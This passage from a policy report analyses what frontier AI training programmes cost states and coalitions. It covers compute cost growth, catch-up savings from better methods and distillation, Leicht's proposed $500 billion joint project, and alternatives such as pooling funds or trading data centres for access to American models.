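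To keep quadrupling their computing power every year, they would then need the whole industry's investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

If the programme's cost grew 1.7-fold a year from the start, states could keep paying for much longer. An economy ten times larger than another could pay for 4.3 years longer, compared with 1.8 years longer if the cost grew 3.5-fold a year. But growth may not slow to 1.7-fold for some years. A $20 billion research programme is only about 2 per cent of this year's AI investment. If its cost grew 3.5-fold a year while total investment grew 1.7-fold, it would take more than five years to equal the total. Several companies run programmes of this size and also need chips to serve customers, so together they would reach that limit sooner,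 though probably not in 2027.

Lenders also seem willing to finance more growth. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for computing equipment and data centres to a plan Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the equipment, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if payments stopped. Broadcom and two investment firms want to use similar loans to fund more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at current prices.

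The next table therefore compares an immediate slowdown with one that comes after two more years of 3.5-fold growth.

| State and limit | Years if growth is 1.7-fold from now on | Years if growth is 3.5-fold for two years, then 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 0.5% | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| United States, 2.5% | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Germany, 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Germany, 2.5% | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| South Korea, 2.5% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

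Only the United States spending at the wartime limit would still be paying when the later slowdown arrived, so the slowdown would not help the others.

Even growth of 1.7-fold a year has to end. At that rate, AI investment would rise from about $1 trillion a year to more than the current US GDP in under seven years. If costs eventually grew no faster than GDP, any state that could afford them at that point could keep paying. Models would still improve, because companies that spend the same amount every year keep adding chips, and each new generation of chips provides more computing per dollar.

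### Paying to follow

A state does not have to match the leader, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year. Better training methods and better data reduce the computation needed, and chips get cheaper.

Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A state that stays one year behind copies a model that cost the leader 3.5 times less than its newest one. It also benefits from a year of better methods and cheaper chips. Together these reduce its bill by a factor of about 16:

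*3.5 × 3 × 1.49 ≈ 15.6*

The $20 billion programme would then cost about $1.3 billion. South Korea could afford that within the normal limit and keep it up for about 1.7 years. But the follower's bill still grows 3.5-fold a year, because each model it copies is more expensive than the last. A state that stays a year behind can keep paying for 2.2 years longer, but not indefinitely. Costs fall over time only for a state that settles for a fixed level of ability and lets the gap widen.

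Estimates of how fast the required computation falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rate of two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study by MIRI, an American AI safety institute. It aimed to measure how quickly followers catch up, which may differ from how quickly the leaders' own methods improve. For each of several scores on a set of tests, the study identified the models that reached the score with less computation than any earlier one, and measured how fast the amount fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average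 was nearly 60-fold. But the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. A critic of the study on the forum LessWrong added that developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests.

Even at twofold, the low end of these ranges, a one-year delay would cut the bill about tenfold. But a small programme may benefit less than average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes in method that save more in larger training runs. Its experiments were far smaller than real training runs, so this conclusion depends on a long extrapolation.

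Followers also save money by training on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3 per cent of the computation. A state that relied on distilling American models would lose access to their answers in a suspension like the one in June 2026, but it could use downloadable models instead.

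### What following has cost so far

Denain and Wu could not tell from the share of spending on final runs whether followers get by with fewer experiments, but their figures for total spending are more encouraging for followers. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research computing as Z.ai in the periods they compared. Yet CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since the period compared, and its published total leaves out hardware it owns, so the true ratio is likely to be smaller than 23.

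Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, concluded that a determined state can always build last year's model. They estimated that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. Their own figures imply an even lower cost. They assume that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. With cheaper chips as well, GPT-4's $40 million training run would now cost about $0.5 million.

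In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) asked what a useful model would cost Brazil or Mexico. They wanted a model good enough for education, legal work and public administration in local languages, not one that matched the frontier. They chose a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That is a seventh of the computation used for GPT-4 and less than a hundredth of that used for Grok 4.

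The researchers compared two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the older A100, and two lengths of run, 90 and 150 days. In every case the government would buy the chips. The total cost was $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s, because the job needed many more A100s. The longer run was cheaper with both chips, since a smaller cluster could finish it. All four versions needed less than 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial park can supply, and cost less than the $52 million that the researchers took as a realistic budget.

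The H100 estimate is probably too low. Malagon and colleagues assumed that the chips would run at 55 per cent of their peak speed for 8-bit calculations. At the speed assumed elsewhere in this report, 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, the run would need nearly three times as many chips and cost about $23 million to $38 million. They also counted only hardware and electricity, so a government would have to pay for staff, data and buildings as well. Their results barely reflect Brazil's 16 per cent import duty, which they describe as significant. But even at ten times the published price, a run on H100s would cost no more than $140 million, which many middle-income countries could afford.

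Running a model of fixed ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price for a given level of test performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. A country that trained a modest model could therefore hope to offer it widely too.

### Whether an older model is enough

Last year's model may not serve the purpose that justified the spending. It would not win the race with China that the American commission had in mind in 2024. In cyber defence, Woodward and Rogoyski note that tasks such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which software to repair first often do not need a frontier model. But they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because a state's attackers may have a better model than its defenders.

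Tests of downloadable models give some idea of how much a delay matters in this field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, so it may have stopped narrowing.

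A few months can make a large difference when the frontier moves suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, though it warned that its results did not show whether downloadable models would make similar jumps. In July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the British and American governments tested whether models could turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot and then the newest large downloadable model, did so in none.

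An older model would do more to address the French council's worry about dependence, but a ministry or company could download a model about six months behind the frontier for free. Paying to train its own makes sense only if the state needs to control how the model is made, wants abilities that the free models lack, or expects developers to stop releasing them.

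## Sharing the cost between states, or buying access instead

A group of rich democracies could jointly fund a frontier AI programme by spending each year about the share of GDP that the United States spent on Apollo in its peak year. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. But he doubts treasuries would agree, and would rather see governments trade data centres for access to American models. Other researchers have proposed cheaper joint projects, and several think most countries should not try to build a frontier model.

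### A $500 billion project

Leicht (2026) made the estimate in *The Moonshot*, within days of the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. His case has two premises: the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead, and no ally can count on Washington for access to them. A country that accepts both needs its own frontier model at almost any price. Leicht has doubts about both, but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

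| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, in data centres that draw 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the members' existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Rented machines and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Grid improvements and power generation | $10 billion |
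| Energy | $3 billion |
| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off, but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $190 billion to $228 billion. Leicht's figure is higher because a new buyer would lack experience and have to compete for scarce chips.

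The staff budget covers seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and some 3,000 others. It also includes $10 billion to compensate recruits for the company shares they would give up by leaving American developers. The budget has some slack, because Leicht sets aside $10 billion for the senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at the $5 million to $8 million a year he suggests paying them. He calls the $80 billion for limiting opposition "a package of bribes". It would subsidise electricity and compensate both regions near the data centres and people who lose out because of the project.

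The larger uncertainty is how fast frontier costs rise. It now takes roughly $20 billion a year to match the computing Anthropic uses for research. Over four years, the total would be $210 billion if the yearly cost grows 1.7-fold a year, $460 billion at 2.4-fold and $1.2 trillion at 3.5-fold, the recent rate. Leicht's $300 billion to $325 billion for bought and rented machines would therefore be enough only if growth slowed soon.

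Leicht would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably stay out at first, because they depend on American security guarantees and still have good relations with Washington. The table spreads the cost evenly over four years. It uses the IMF's GDP estimates for 2026, with an assumed combined GDP of roughly $4 trillion for Canada and Australia.

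| Coalition | Combined GDP | Yearly share at $500 billion | Yearly share at $600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Canada, Australia | $27 trillion | 0.47% | 0.56% |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $38 trillion | 0.33% | 0.40% |

The smaller coalition would have to spend $125 billion a year for four years, a share slightly above Apollo's peak of 0.4 per cent but below the 0.8 per cent for all of NASA. European NATO members and Canada raised their defence spending by more than that, $139 billion, in 2025.

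The $600 billion column shows how delay would raise the cost. In an interview with 80,000 Hours on 19 June 2026, Leicht said that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer, American developers further ahead and Washington more alert to the project. On that estimate, the project already costs close to $600 billion, which takes the smaller coalition just past 0.5 per cent of GDP, a reasonable limit for a normal budget change. Leicht expects that by the time governments had agreed on $600 billion, they would need about $1 trillion.

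Members would have to pay most of the money at the start, with no right to withdraw it. A company built like today's leading developers would run the project, and a senior official from each country would liaise with its government. Leicht thinks the company could release a frontier model about two years after launch. That looks optimistic, since the typical wait from approval to the first working chips is 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany. To meet that schedule, the project would have to rely on rented machines and faster host countries, or on emergency measures like those that let Germany build gas import terminals within ten months in 2022.

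### Lower estimates and an American-led alternative

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a similar partnership in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, but use much lower figures. They expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Much of the difference arises because Leicht's $500 billion covers four years of a whole programme rather than a single run or cluster. They note that their figures are not annual budgets and that their method has significant limitations.

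The blueprint's projection of cluster costs is already too low. It puts the leading cluster in 2026 at $5.7 billion, counting only chips, servers and networking. If such equipment makes up 65 per cent of a data centre's cost, a site as large as Colossus 2 contains about $23 billion worth, more than the blueprint projected for 2028. Abecassis and colleagues also assumed that five European gigafactories would each have at least 100,000 chips by 2027, but the sites will probably open later and may start with far fewer chips.

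The blueprint proposes concentrating on promising research directions and on reliability, so its plan does not depend entirely on matching American spending. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier while spending less. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. That count includes people who have moved to American companies and might be willing to return, so fewer than 87 are available now.

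*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website that draws on the blueprint, explains that training suits joint funding because its cost does not depend on how many people use the model. If ten countries each trained a similar model, they would pay for the same work ten times. The cost of running a model rises with use, and each country can pay for as much as it needs.

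The article says a leading model could soon cost several billion dollars and that mid-sized economies could still afford one together. But that estimate covers only the final training run. A joint project would also have to pay for experiments, on which OpenAI spent far more than on final training runs in 2024.

Belfield, who estimated in 2024 that frontier clusters would cost more than $100 billion by about 2030, proposed a US-led partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Allies in that programme belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their firms can bid for contracts and how soon they get the aircraft. Belfield argues that lenders might charge less if several governments each borrowed part of the money, because this would spread the risk. The partners would start with a pilot project and order a future generation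 of chips in advance.

The clusters would be in the United States, and Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting its allies. The allies would save money, but they would still depend on the US government for access, which is what worried them in June 2026. Belfield considers a project without the United States second best, but useful partly because the threat of one might persuade the US government to offer its allies better terms.

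### What pooling does not solve

Members would first have to agree on how much each of them pays. Abecassis and colleagues suggest following CERN, the European physics laboratory, where contributions are proportional. Members could provide money, computing capacity, data or researchers, and receive access according to what they gave. If they paid in proportion to GDP, Germany would owe about $18 billion a year in Leicht's larger coalition and $26 billion in the smaller one. Contributions in kind would be harder to value, since a country offering land and electricity would want its partners to count them at a high price.

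Pooling also gives states less extra time than its scale suggests. If the cost of research computing started at $20 billion and grew 3.5-fold a year, it would pass 0.5 per cent of the smaller coalition's GDP after 1.5 years and the larger one's after 1.8. It would pass the same share of GDP after 1.7 years for the United States and 0.3 for Germany alone. Either coalition could therefore pay for about as long as the United States, but to continue beyond that it would need slower cost growth or revenue from customers.

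The proposals differ on who should control the project. Leicht wants to leave technical decisions to the company and give votes only to the core members. Other countries could buy guaranteed access one level below that of the core members. Brookings recommends requiring a large majority for major spending decisions, so that no single country could dominate or block the project. Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license the finished model, run it centrally or release it openly. A country that expects an open release has less reason to pay for membership.

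Brookings contrasts Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, an attempt to build a shared European cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, customers with binding orders and responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and nobody was responsible for a product. The EU's gigafactory scheme already pools public money, but divides it among as many as seven sites and gives no one the task of producing a frontier model.

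The greatest danger to a coalition is that members leave to make a separate deal with the United States. In Leicht's example, the United States offers Britain large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls. Britain would save perhaps $14 billion a year and get good models sooner, but the remaining members would have to cover its share. The rule that members cannot reclaim money already paid is meant to prevent such departures, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join.

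There are already signs of this pull. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that at the G7 summit in June the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada, a core member in Leicht's plan, agreed, but the summit produced nothing binding. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed American-led AI agreements. It said they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its main target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among allies.

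The US government could also block chip sales to the project. Leicht proposes threatening in response to withhold what American chipmakers need, including Dutch chipmaking machines and, if South Korea joined, memory. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby the US government to let the sales continue. But the coalition he thinks most likely to form excludes South Korea and Japan, so it would lack the memory and much of the equipment needed to make the threat convincing. Brookings advises against such threats because they would invite the confrontation the allies want to avoid.

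### Buying or bargaining for access

Four months before the suspension, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should concentrate on using frontier AI well in their governments and economies. They argued that these countries could lead in adopting AI but were never going to win the race to build it. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper, lists questions this strategy leaves open, including what contracts and institutions could guarantee lasting access to imported models, and how to support citizens if income moves from wages to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. A government that saves money by not building a cluster could still lose tax revenue through these shifts in income.

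Leicht's preferred way for a country to secure access is to help a company such as Anthropic open a large data centre quickly, in return for a promise to release its models in that country whenever it releases them in the United States. He thinks there is a realistic chance that the companies would pay for the buildings. But the country would need to deliver about a gigawatt within one to two years, and typical waits in Britain, South Korea and Germany are much longer. A government that wanted such a deal might get more from spending on power lines and faster permits than from buying chips.

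He would make these deals with companies rather than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a negotiation. Talks on a technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble in December 2025, when American negotiators brought up food safety standards. A company with a valuable data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off the host country.

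Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that companies would be powerless if the government ordered them to stop. Leicht replied that the June suspension had treated all markets alike, so it would not have broken a promise of equal access. The suspension did affect all markets alike, but the order applied only to foreign nationals, so a company that could check nationality would have had to break its promise. Leicht accepts that access to the most sensitive models would need shared security standards as well as data centres.

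Other writers want countries to rely less on any one supplier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and combining several suppliers. The UAE chose alignment and used its capital and energy resources to win privileged access to American technology, but a junior partner can do little if the stronger one changes its priorities. Chatham House does not expect the EU to become a frontier leader, though it thinks pooling resources would give members more bargaining power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) recommends supporting open-source AI instead of building a national equivalent of ChatGPT.

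Critics who want more independence also object to offers of data centres. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying European industry to American developers would deepen their hold over it. A data centre could also cost the host's treasury more than it appears to if the host wins it with cheap electricity and tax breaks.

Brookings thinks scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will do little to change the balance of power, and recommends a joint effort in industrial AI and robotics. Even that would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions.

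Part of its answer is to use money that governments already spend. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to jointly developed AI, suppliers could count on €20 billion a year, twice the total public contribution planned for the gigafactories. This would not need a new tax or joint borrowing. However, it would leave less for current purchases, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers.

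### Whether the price is a reason to do nothing

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become "a case for doing nothing". Leicht dismisses anything cheaper as inadequate and then says the full project will not happen. A minister could easily conclude that accepting dependence is the only choice left.

The reply proposes that the same countries first form a coalition to bargain for access. The coalition would combine Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. It could fail as Leicht's could, with Washington winning over its members one by one, but the members would find this out before spending $500 billion. If they stayed together and still could not get access, they could use the same organisation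 to build a model.

As guywj acknowledges, there is some evidence against this plan. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, yet it gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, because the United States could apply pressure through defence, finance and trade, where it was much stronger. A larger group of states might resist better, but no one has tried it.

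Bargaining first also takes time, and Leicht expects the price of building a model to rise with delay. Suppose a coalition bargains for a year and, if it fails, builds a model for $700 billion instead of $500 billion. If the chance of winning access is *p*, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × $700 billion, which is less than $500 billion if *p* is above about 29 per cent. This calculation treats guaranteed access as equal to owning a model and leaves out the cost of bargaining, and both simplifications favour bargaining first. It also assumes that the coalition would otherwise build at once, which no government has proposed, so in practice bargaining would cause very little delay.

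Leicht's position is closer to this reply than the essay suggests. He told 80,000 Hours that he still hopes for an arrangement in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply what they do best. He disagrees mainly about what to do if that fails.

### What states can afford and what they should pay for

Judging by GDP, debt and the growth of training costs, a coalition could pay $125 billion a year, at least for a few years. The need for every EU government to agree to joint borrowing can still stop a rich group of countries from raising money they could easily repay. Even if a coalition can afford the project, it may be a poor use of public money, because none of this shows that the resulting model would be worth $500 billion.

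That depends on how likely the project is to succeed and how much success would be worth. If the chance of reaching the frontier is one in four, spending $500 billion is worthwhile only if a frontier model would be worth more than $2 trillion to the coalition's members. They would own the company, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If the joint company were worth as much, security and independence would have to be worth the other $1 trillion, or about 4 per cent of the smaller coalition's yearly GDP. If the chance were one in two, the company's value would almost justify the spending by itself. But Leicht expects the joint company to appeal less to investors than its American rivals do, and it would probably need subsidies after the first four years.

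American control over chips matters mainly for this second question. If the United States refused to sell chips to the coalition, the coalition would have the same budget but a much smaller chance of producing a model with it.

The two proposals for an independent project differ most sharply on the value of falling just short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership that never reached the frontier would still bring researchers home, build useful datasets and help governments use AI. Leicht thinks a model that stays a few months behind would not solve the problem, because followers could no longer learn from the best models if Washington restricted access to them, and importing them would be cheaper if it did not.

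His argument doesn't cover short interruptions like the one in June, when an older model under national control could have kept services running. But Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and governments can download models about six months behind the frontier for free. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences forbid military use and that security agencies may stop future releases. The licence restrictions affect only some models, and a state can keep any model it has already downloaded. Neither objection seems strong enough to justify a $500 billion project, though a smaller project might be worthwhile as insurance.

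Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, offers finance ministries a test for such smaller projects. A government should fund an AI capability at home only if the bargaining power it creates is worth more than the best alternative use of the money. Bargaining power here means that if others walked away, they would lose more than the government would. If a project fails the test, the government should share the cost with its neighbours or buy from a supplier on terms that let it leave.

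Switzerland's Apertus illustrates the test. Public institutions trained this open model using more than 10 million chip-hours. Renting that much computing at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour would cost at least $15 million to $30 million. Anyone can use the model, so Switzerland cannot withhold it to win concessions. Christoph would count its cost as spending on research or standards-setting rather than sovereignty.

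Japan's experience shows that a government can have bargaining power without spending much. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. This put pressure on South Korean companies at no public cost, but it also drove them to find other suppliers. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes one of those chemicals, for $6 billion. Christoph argues that the purchase added little to the power Japan already had through its export laws.

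The test is hard to apply to a frontier model because a ministry would have to put a price on bargaining power, and Christoph does not explain how. But the ministry would at least have to name the supplier or government it hopes to influence. Christoph also allows spending to keep a future choice open, if each stage has a fixed budget and a date on which the government either renews the funding or stops.

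Leicht has said he would start building only if governments wanted the project and Washington either blocked deals that exchange data centres for access or restricted chips even for allied sites. The American chip rule of November 2026 did not go that far, since it did not cover Germany, France, Britain, Japan or South Korea.
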